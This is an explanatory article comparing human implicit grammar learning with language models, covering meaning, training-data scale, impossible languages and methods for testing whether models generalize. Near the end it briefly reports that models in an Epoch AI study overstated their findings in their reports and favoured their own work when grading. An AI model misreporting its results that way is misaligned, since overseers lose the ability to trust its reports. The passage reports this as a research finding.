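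The benchmark also measures something different from what Reber studied. In the procedural items, the prompt states the rule, so the model has to remember an instruction rather than discover a structure. The conditioning items are closer to Reber's work because the model has to learn from what happens. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7% on these items and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41.7%, although Claude scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the procedural items.

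The comparison with people is not very useful. Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students in computer science took the test and all scored 100% on all three kinds of item. But the highest band on the models' scoring scale for priming ends at 95, so the human and model scores can't be on the same scale. Language models judged 94% of the items. A second judge from another company produced nearly the same ranking of the models, so the ranking is less likely to depend on the choice of judge.

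## Form, meaning and the limits of the comparison

MSSVS is well-formed in the small grammar, but it doesn't mean anything. Psychologists use such strings so that people can't judge them by what they already know about the world. As a result, the experiments test only the learning of form. Someone who understands "A bat is stuck in the window" knows what the sentence is about and what would make it true, but MSSVS isn't about anything and can't be true or false. A model could therefore have all five abilities from the first section for this grammar and still know nothing about what English sentences mean. A model that failed might still know a great deal about meaning, since nobody needs to sort strings of letters to follow a conversation.

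### Learning which words go with which things

In 2005, the linguist John Williams tested whether people can pick up a link between form and meaning without noticing it. Participants learned four invented words that came before nouns, much like "this" and "that". He told them that *gi* and *ro* were for near things and *ul* and *ne* for far ones, but not that the choice also depended on whether the thing was alive:

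| | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Near | gi | ro |
| Far | ul | ne |

Participants worked through sentences such as "At the fair they threw balls at ne plates", then chose words for new phrases. Those who reported no awareness that the correct word depended on whether the noun referred to something alive still chose correctly more often than chance.

*Bidirectional Transfer between Metaphorical Related Domains in Implicit Learning of Form-Meaning Connections* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2013) adapted this design for 32 volunteers in China, using four rare Chinese characters. The hidden rule concerned the size of objects, such as a plaza or a plate, for half of the volunteers, and the power of people, such as a king or a soldier, for the other half. The test used new nouns of both kinds. Volunteers trained on objects got 62% right for objects and 65% for people, while those trained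 on people got 57% right for people and 59% for objects. A preference for certain characters can't explain these results, because the researchers swapped the characters' meanings for half of each group.

Unlike in transfer to new letters, volunteers didn't have to work out a mapping during the test, because they already associated size with power, as English speakers do when they call someone a "big name". They attributed fewer than 5% of their answers to rules or memory. Answers they attributed to intuition were 65% correct, while those they called guesses were 52% correct, which is not reliably above chance. So they often knew that an answer was right, apparently without knowing why.

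Researchers disagree about whether people in these experiments are unaware of the rule, as they do for grammars. In 2010, Hama and Leow changed Williams's procedure and his criteria for including participants, and found no learning without awareness. *Triangulating measures of awareness* (2015) suggests that such conflicts may come partly from how researchers measure awareness, for example by having people think aloud during the experiment or interviewing them afterwards. The choice of measure matters because some people do work out the rule, as 7 of 37 did in Williams's first experiment. More recently, in *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, Williams and Xue found above-chance scores among people who neither reported the rule nor recognized it. This result is harder to dismiss because recognizing a rule is usually easier than describing it.

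People learn only some links of this kind. Leung and Williams found evidence in reaction times that people can implicitly learn which invented words go with which roles in an event. But according to Guo and colleagues, participants showed no learning in experiments where the rule depended on the relative size of two objects. One explanation is that people automatically register whether something is alive, but have to work out which of two things is larger. Another is that people more readily learn distinctions that matter in the grammar of languages they already speak. On either explanation, participants already have the concept and learn only which word goes with it.

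A language model might pass Williams's test without any contact with animals or plates. Words for animals occur with verbs like "sleep" and "bite", and words for plates mostly don't, so a model could separate the two kinds of noun from the words around them. The same experiment might therefore test both form and meaning in people but only form in a model, unless text can convey meaning.

### Whether text can convey meaning

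The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. In their view, meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of the people. It can pass for that person in small talk. But when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

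Today's chatbots would give her sensible advice, since people have written a lot about bears and sticks. The story is therefore a poor guide to what text-trained systems can do, although Bender and Koller could still deny that the advice means anything to the system that produces it. A more direct reply is that referring to things may not require contact with them. People can talk about Aristotle without having met him, because they use the name as others do, and perhaps a model can refer to bears in the same way. But people who borrow the name "Aristotle" have met other people, whereas a text-trained model would have to borrow all its words.

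Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another. Their argument is most convincing for words like "aunt". Someone who knows that an aunt is a parent's sister has most of the meaning, even if they have never met one. Likewise, the word "unicorn" has meaning although nobody has met a unicorn. Text contains a lot of information about such relations, and models evidently use some of it. For example, the model that Treutlein and colleagues trained on distances could name the food of City 50337 because it had connected the city with Paris.

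The usual objection is that relations don't determine what words stand for. The letters in BDDCD are related to one another in the same way as those in MSSVS, so someone who knew only the relations couldn't tell which alphabet was in use. The relations among English words might also fit something other than the world. Natural languages are so large and irregular that an accidental fit seems unlikely, but their size and irregularity don't explain what connects the word "bear" with bears.

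Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a different argument, based on speakers' intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that her statement is false. If so, what she said depends on what she intended, even when another interpretation is more natural. They extend this to all words, because any sound could have meant something else and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a shoe or a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English. They argue that models have no such intentions and that their outputs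 therefore have no meaning.

This argument doesn't depend on contact with things, so the reply about Aristotle doesn't answer it. If Sita merely repeats what someone else said about a bat, her words take their meaning from that person's intentions. But a model might have something that does the same job as an intention. If it then writes about wings instead of a cricket match, something in the network has distinguished the two kinds of bat. It is unclear whether that is enough. One could also object that an automated announcement of a delayed train means that the train is late, although the software intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the railway's staff intended passengers to understand it that way, while nobody planned the particular sentences a chatbot writes.

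Their conclusion is also less damaging than it sounds, because they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. Experiments can test how consistently a model handles relations between concepts, as in the work on haiku and rhyme schemes, but they can't settle whether that consistency is enough for meaning.

The heads in Llama that respond to "same as the first" are a good counterexample, whatever one thinks about meaning, to some linguists' claim that models trained on strings can represent only the statistics of strings. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) compares this claim to concluding that people can represent only patterns of sound, because they learn language from sounds.

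### How much language each learner gets

Children hear far less language than models are trained on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts a child's exposure at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 25 trillion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 3.5 million years to hear as many.

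In the BabyLM challenge, now in its fourth year (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), researchers train models on human-sized amounts of text, up to 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of correct and faulty sentences and compares the probabilities a model assigns to each, as Hu and Levy did. The best model they found, GPT-BERT, got 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people get about 90%. GPT-BERT is trained to fill in hidden words as well as to predict the next token. GPT-2, which is trained only to predict the next token, got 75% after 100 million words.

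These scores show that models can learn much of English grammar from an amount of text a person might encounter. But the models do much worse on constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from examples. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) introduced a test of these constructions. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. Even with more text, it was hardly better than chance at judging how questions are formed. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results neither prove nor refute the idea that children need innate knowledge of grammar. That seems right, particularly since later models may do better.

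The comparison also favors the models more than the word counts suggest. Researchers typically train a model on the same text three to ten times, so a budget of 100 million words can mean a billion words of training. The text often has little in common with what children hear. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children, and much of the rest came from educational web pages and synthetic text. The kind of text seems to matter little, though. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia. Children also see what people are talking about and can ask questions, which no amount of transcribed speech provides.

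Children may need less language because they get better at learning it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this with parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In a simplified form of his model, the odds that a child of age t says a particular word are

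odds = c × t^κ

where c depends on the child and the word, and κ measures acceleration. If every time a child hears a word counts equally, κ is 1. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a child says a certain word at 20 months. With κ = 1, the chance at 22 months is 22%. With κ = 11, it is 42%. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. He also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and a similar measure of how they learned individual words came out close to 1.

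The difference is so large that measurement details probably don't explain all of it. However, parents can report only what a child says, and toddlers get better at speaking as well as at learning words. A model's score comes from its probabilities, so it has no such limit. Frank's models were also small. Large models can often use a new word after a single example in the prompt, though they have usually read far more text than any child hears.

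### Participants who know the experiment

A large model's training text probably includes many descriptions of artificial grammar learning, which Reber's volunteers had never heard of. Published articles contain the standard strings, the designs, the typical scores and the psychologists' explanations of them. A model that recognizes Williams's *gi*, *ro*, *ul* and *ne* may have learned in training that being alive is what matters, before it is given any examples. It might also imitate the published results when asked to act as a participant. Developers seldom publish their full training text, so researchers usually can't check whether it includes these articles, and nobody appears to have measured how much this exposure affects the experiments with prompts.

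Using new strings from a new grammar prevents a model from recalling the answers, and Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars for their test. But the model still isn't naive, because its training data includes many puzzles that ask for the rule behind some examples, and the prompt usually states that there is a rule. If the strings and the question are in the same prompt, there is also no earlier phase in which the model could learn without trying to. Small networks trained from scratch, like those of Alamia and colleagues, avoid these problems, but they are poor substitutes for the models people use.

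The word "implicit" therefore means something different for models. When psychologists call knowledge implicit or unconscious, they are making a claim about awareness, though they disagree about how to test it. Ma and Xu's *Implicit In-Context Learning* measured what models answered and what they could report, but didn't test awareness. Asking a model whether it was guessing doesn't test awareness either, because people use "guess" to describe an experience, while a model may use the word because people do so in similar situations. A model's reported confidence can still be useful if it is higher for correct answers. A mismatch would show only that the model reports its knowledge badly, and wouldn't be evidence of either an unconscious or a conscious mind.

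### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

If models learn language as people do, the same things should be hard for both. Some simple rules appear in no known human language, such as putting a marker exactly four words after the verb. Noam Chomsky and others attribute this to innate limits on what people can learn, and call languages with such rules impossible. In 2023, Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that they are therefore irrelevant to linguistics.

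Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes a 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on English and on three distorted versions of it. In one version, they split each sentence at a random point and reversed the second part. The networks did nearly as well on the grammar of the distorted versions as on English grammar.

Julie Kallini and colleagues found the opposite in 2024 with small transformers modelled on GPT-2. They made a dozen impossible languages, mostly by shuffling words, and the models learned ordinary English faster and better than nearly all of them. The exception was "word hop", in which a marker four words after the verb shows whether the verb is singular or plural. Models predicted this language about as well as English overall, but did clearly worse on a test of the marker itself. The researchers explained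 much of the pattern by information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together, which shuffling disrupts.

Critics replied that this isn't a specifically human bias. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages models found difficult were simply more complex, or random. The linguist Tim Hunter objected to Kallini and colleagues' word hop test because it compared a marker four words after the verb with one right next to it, so the models may have struggled with the distance and not with the counting. Hunter proposed comparing word hop with a more natural rule that he thought models would find harder.

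Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on each language and six distortions of it, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would produce, but the results varied widely by distortion. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, as information locality predicts. Reversing whole sentences made it harder in only two, and so did swapping the first and third words, though that swap leaves most of a long sentence intact, so one wouldn't expect much effect. Ziv and colleagues also tokenized text differently and used different training settings, which they acknowledge could have changed the outcome.

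Reversal is a special case, because probability theory gives little reason to expect an effect. The probability of a whole sentence is the same in either direction:

p(first word) × p(second | first) × … = p(last word) × p(second-last | last) × …

A perfect predictor would therefore have the same total penalty on English and reversed English. One direction may still be easier for a real model, but success with reversed text is weak evidence that the model has no biases.

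In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on distorted English than on the matching ordinary text.

| Distortion | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
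| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Full reversal | 1.1% | −0.5% | – | – |

Larger models had less trouble with every distortion that follows a rule, but not with random shuffling, which has no rule to learn. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. A simpler explanation is that the Llama and Qwen models, which had trained on 9 to 18 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text before the experiment, needed only to learn how the distorted sentences correspond to normal ones. Similarly, an English speaker can learn to read sentences backwards, but that doesn't show that a child could learn backwards English as a first language. Among the Qwen models, which all had the same amount of earlier training,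 size made only a modest difference.

The evidence about humans in this comparison is weak. *Language Re-generation* (2026) calls it limited and notes that one often-cited study concerned a single person. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites brain scans by Musso and colleagues as evidence that people process possible and impossible languages differently. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants in that study learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. The participants were also not infants learning a first language, and it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible one.

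Models seem to have some biases that suit human languages, especially a preference for patterns among nearby words. It is much less clear that models share the biases that would make a language impossible for people to learn, or that people's biases are as strict as Chomsky supposed.

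## Testing whether a model will generalize reliably

To rely on a model, people need to know how it will handle material it hasn't seen. The claim that a model has learned the small grammar is a prediction about such material. A useful test therefore includes items that a model that has learned the rule would answer differently from one using a simpler method. Psychologists identified most of the necessary controls only after running experiments without them.

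### Five checks

Suppose the claim is that a model has learned rule R. A high score on new items is much better evidence if the researchers have also done the following:

1. Test an uninformed learner on the same items, such as a copy of the model trained on a different rule, because 50% is not always the right baseline.
2. Match correct and incorrect items on surface frequency, so that chunk strength and new pairs don't give the answer away.
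3. Change the vocabulary, and in one version of the test tell the model which new symbol stands for which old one.
4. Set a different task that needs the same rule.
5. Compare confidence with accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The second check takes some care. In the small grammar, MVRX is well-formed and VXRX isn't, though both consist of permitted pairs. An R that follows V leads to state 2, where X can come next, but an R that follows X leads back to state 4, where it can't. A model that had stored only pairs would accept both strings. A model that had stored every permitted triple, opening and ending would sort all strings from this grammar correctly, so no sorting test in the old letters could distinguish it from a model with the rule. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants those strings sorted,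 but anyone else needs the third and fourth checks.

Researchers can also give a model items that contain no information about the answer. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift cipher had produced them. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, but each model clearly preferred some of the 26 answers, and the preferences differed between models. If the correct answers on a test happen to match a model's preferences, its score will be too high.

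### Two invented models with the same score

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B were both trained on strings from the small grammar. Each classifies 200 new strings, half of them well-formed, and gets 180 (90%) right. The uninformed model was trained on a different grammar.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Uninformed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 200 strings | 90% | 90% | 60% |
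| 400 strings matched on frequency | 58% | 88% | 55% |
| 400 matched strings in new letters, with the correspondence given | 53% | 82% | 52% |
| Listing every letter that can come next | 22% | 79% | 18% |

The strings in the original test fall into two groups. In a group of 160, every ill-formed string contained a pair that never occurred in training, and Model A got 156 right. In the other 40, the well-formed and ill-formed strings consisted of equally common pairs, and Model A got 24 right, which is not reliably better than guessing.

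Forty strings are too few to settle the matter, so the researchers make 400 more of the second kind. Model A now gets 58%, three points more than the uninformed model. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.58 × 0.42/400 + 0.55 × 0.45/400) = 0.035

or 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce the whole gap. The other two tests give much the same result. The 90% is still good evidence that Model A notices new pairs, but it is very weak evidence that the model knows the grammar.

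Model B's score drops only two points when the strings are matched, and the model still does well on strings with new letters. It can also apply what it learned to a task that involves no sorting.

The models also differ in how well their confidence predicts whether they are right. On the 400 matched strings, Model A is more than 90% confident in 380 of its answers, and 220 of those (58%) are right. Model B is that confident in 320 answers, and 304 of them (95%) are right. Of its other 80 answers, 48 (60%) are right. A person using Model B could check those 80 by hand and accept the rest with an error rate of 5%, but with Model A they would have to check every answer.

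Model B still gets one matched string in eight wrong. If all the test strings had three to six letters, the test doesn't measure how well the model would handle strings of thirty letters.

### Accuracy that depends on how common the answer is

Model A did well when a surface statistic gave the answer and poorly when it didn't. For language models in general, the main warning sign is accuracy that depends on how common the answer or task is in ordinary text, when the rule is the same for common and rare cases.

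In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this because models first learn to predict the next word, which is called autoregression. They reasoned that such models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with exactly one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Common | Rare |
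|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | How likely the decoded sentence was | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How likely the reversed list was | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Which version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift cipher | How likely the original sentence was | 21% | 11% |

Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over a hundred times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12, though neither is harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

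The equation that Cheng and colleagues use for their random strings helps to explain such mistakes. Ignoring noise, it is

log odds of an answer = log odds before reading the prompt + evidence from the prompt

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary sentence was 50 times as likely beforehand. The model will then favour the ordinary sentence by 5 to 1. With stronger evidence, say 1,000 to 1, it would get the answer right. This suggests that more accurate decoding should shrink the effect of frequency without necessarily removing it. (The equation describes a model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues don't assume that models actually calculate this way.)

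Results on the early reasoning model o1-preview fit that pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it some of the same tasks. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of tasks, where it did about as well as on common ones. But its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

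The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the tasks got harder. O1 sorted ordinary lists of words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with *i*, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. Its accuracy at forming acronyms was 100% using the first letters of words and 99.9% using the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second task. A test that is too easy can therefore hide the gap in accuracy, though the gap may still show in the length of the model's reasoning.

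O1-preview is more than two years old, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current models. A frequency effect doesn't prove that a model has no rule, as with the nouns GPT-J formed from adjectives, but it makes an average score misleading for anyone whose material is rarer than the test's.

### When the prompt's rules contradict habit

A more demanding test gives the model a rule that conflicts with what it has learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, which they presented at a 2026 conference, gave 11 models short computer programs and a complete set of formal rules for running them. The models had to work out the final value of every variable. There were three versions of the rules:

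1. In the standard version, every symbol had its usual meaning.
2. In the swapped version, familiar symbols traded meanings. For example, + meant subtraction and − meant addition.
3. In the third version, unfamiliar letters from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual symbols.

In the second version, relying on habit leads to the wrong answer, and in the third, habit doesn't help. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on about 160 human-written programs, using one of the researchers' two notations for the rules.

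| Model | Standard | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, with chain of thought | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most of the models could match the formal rules to descriptions of them almost perfectly, including the rules with swapped symbols. So they understood the notation, much as a model can define a concept that it then misapplies. Five of the six did better with symbols they had rarely seen than with familiar ones whose meaning had changed, which suggests that habit was the main problem. When the researchers wrote the rules in the other notation, QwQ's score with the swapped symbols fell from 71% to 7%, so even a good result may depend on how the rules are written.

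The models may have ignored the rules less often than the lowest scores suggest. An answer counted as correct only if every variable in it was correct, and a program may use the swapped symbols many times. A model that used the new meaning 95% of the time would make no mistakes across 20 uses in only 36% of cases.

Gemini's results show that models can follow rules that go against habit, at least in short programs. Habit evidently matters more when there is more to keep track of. On much longer computer-generated programs (median length almost 800 lines), Gemini got 69% right with the standard rules, 26% with swapped symbols and 49% with new symbols.

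A follow-up by Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, made the task easier in case the long calculations had caused the poor results. Models only had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. Each faulty program was made from a working one by introducing a single error, such as dividing by zero, so the two were otherwise closely matched. The open models tested still did especially poorly with swapped or new symbols.

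### Good predictions from a bad map

The tests so far measure whether a model applies a rule. But a model can predict well without a correct picture of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point and a destination, then a list of directions such as north or east. The street map works like a finite-state grammar, with 4,580 intersections as states and 9,846 streets as arrows.

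The usual test checks whether the model's next move is legal. The trained models passed almost every time, while an untrained network passed 3% of the time. But this test can be very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chose columns at random, without using any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

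They therefore proposed two stricter tests. In the first, the model should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same place and have the same destination. In the small grammar, for instance, anything that can follow M can also follow MSS. In the second, the two routes lead to different places, and the model should find the continuations that are possible from only one of them. A model trained on shortest routes scored 10% on the first test and found 20% of the distinguishing continuations in the second. A model trained on random routes scored 50% on the first and 100% on the second.

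To test whether this mattered in practice, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one, as if a street were closed. The table shows how often the model still reached its destination along real streets.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

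The shortest routes averaged about 40 steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of that length has about a one-in-three chance of at least one. The fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

The model trained on random routes was larger and had far more training data, which could account for some of its advantage. But a third model of the same large size, trained on near-shortest routes, failed in much the same way as the first. It also had less data than the random-route model, but the variety of the random routes more likely explains the difference. Random routes pass through each intersection in many different ways, so a model can't rely on a few common paths.

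### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also helps solve other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

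They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already represents what the force depends on. Its predictions were poor. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's:

Newton's law: F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

One of the formulas found: F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it started from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

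Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing strengths. The models mostly did badly, though they could surely have stated Newton's law. The prompt called the strengths only "outcomes", so the models first had to recognize them as forces.

A reply from Stanford traces the transformer's failure to its design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. They used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to small errors. How much of the orbit the network could use then determined what it learned:

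- With 100 earlier positions, its internal activity represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.
- With only two earlier positions, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

The network with more positions made better long-range predictions, so it is the better choice for someone who needs only orbits. It had learned something true about orbits, but not the part that would help with other problems in physics. The experiment depended on the researchers already knowing that two positions are enough to work out the next one. It showed that the network with fewer positions contained the force, but not that the network could use the force for a new task.

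The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also illustrates why a test needs an untrained baseline and more than one task. They trained networks on the moves of the board game Othello, then taught them arbitrary labels for a few boards. A network that represents the board should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so training on millions of games had not improved the score. But when the task was to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was 96% correct and the untrained one 75%. The trained transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the first test did not detect.

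### A puzzle that is too easy

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how misleading a random sample can be. In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia trained a small GPT on a million solutions to randomly scrambled puzzles, and it then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new ones. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

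However, the model failed when the puzzle needed only one move, and when it was already solved and the model only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so checking its confidence would not have caught the mistakes.

This happens because easy puzzles are extremely rare. About one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would contain 0.3 such puzzles on average. People find these puzzles easy because they understand the goal, whereas the model had learned to imitate solutions that started far from the goal.

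The demonstration used a small model trained on one narrow source of data, and large language models have seen far more variety, but it suggests two additions to the five checks. Test items should include extreme cases as well as typical ones, even if the extreme cases look too easy. Researchers should also measure calibration separately on unusual items, because a model can be well calibrated on familiar material and badly overconfident on other material.

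### Proofs, tests and open-ended work

Despite these failures, models can do more than match fragments. A LessWrong post from December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A model that solves an open problem can't be recalling the solution. It can reuse pieces of known proofs, as mathematicians do, but it has to combine them in a new way, and each step has to follow from the ones before.

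Proofs also have an advantage that most answers lack. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. According to a post by Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and human experts have understood it. With a checker like this, a model that is usually wrong can still produce a result that is right. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

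1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a proof it accepts is reliable even though a typical attempt isn't. A record of proved theorems is therefore strong evidence of what models can do, but much weaker evidence of how often they are right when nobody checks. The checker also confirms only the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that statement means what they intended.

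Testing gives a weaker guarantee than a proof that a program always solves the puzzle, which would cover every arrangement. If a program passes 300 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%, since a program that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to cases like the ones tested. Bhatia's model failed on two of 3,000 random puzzles, but a user couldn't infer from that how it handles the easiest ones.

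When a rule can be written down, it is often better to have the model write a program than apply the rule itself. A short program can follow the six states of the small grammar without favouring common strings, and a person can inspect and test it. McCoy and colleagues, in their work on o1, also suggest that running code might overcome a model's sensitivity to probability. Thimmaiah and colleagues got their correct answers by running each program with software that followed the rules they had given the models, and such software is just as accurate when plus and minus are swapped.

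Much work has no such checker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI describe a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and they overstated their findings in their reports.

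A month later, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but Claude scored 17 points higher on these tasks. So even a broad set of benchmarks can miss a large difference in how well models do a particular job.

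These results may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Letting models grade their own work does not yet solve this problem, because in Epoch AI's tests they preferred their own output to better work by people.
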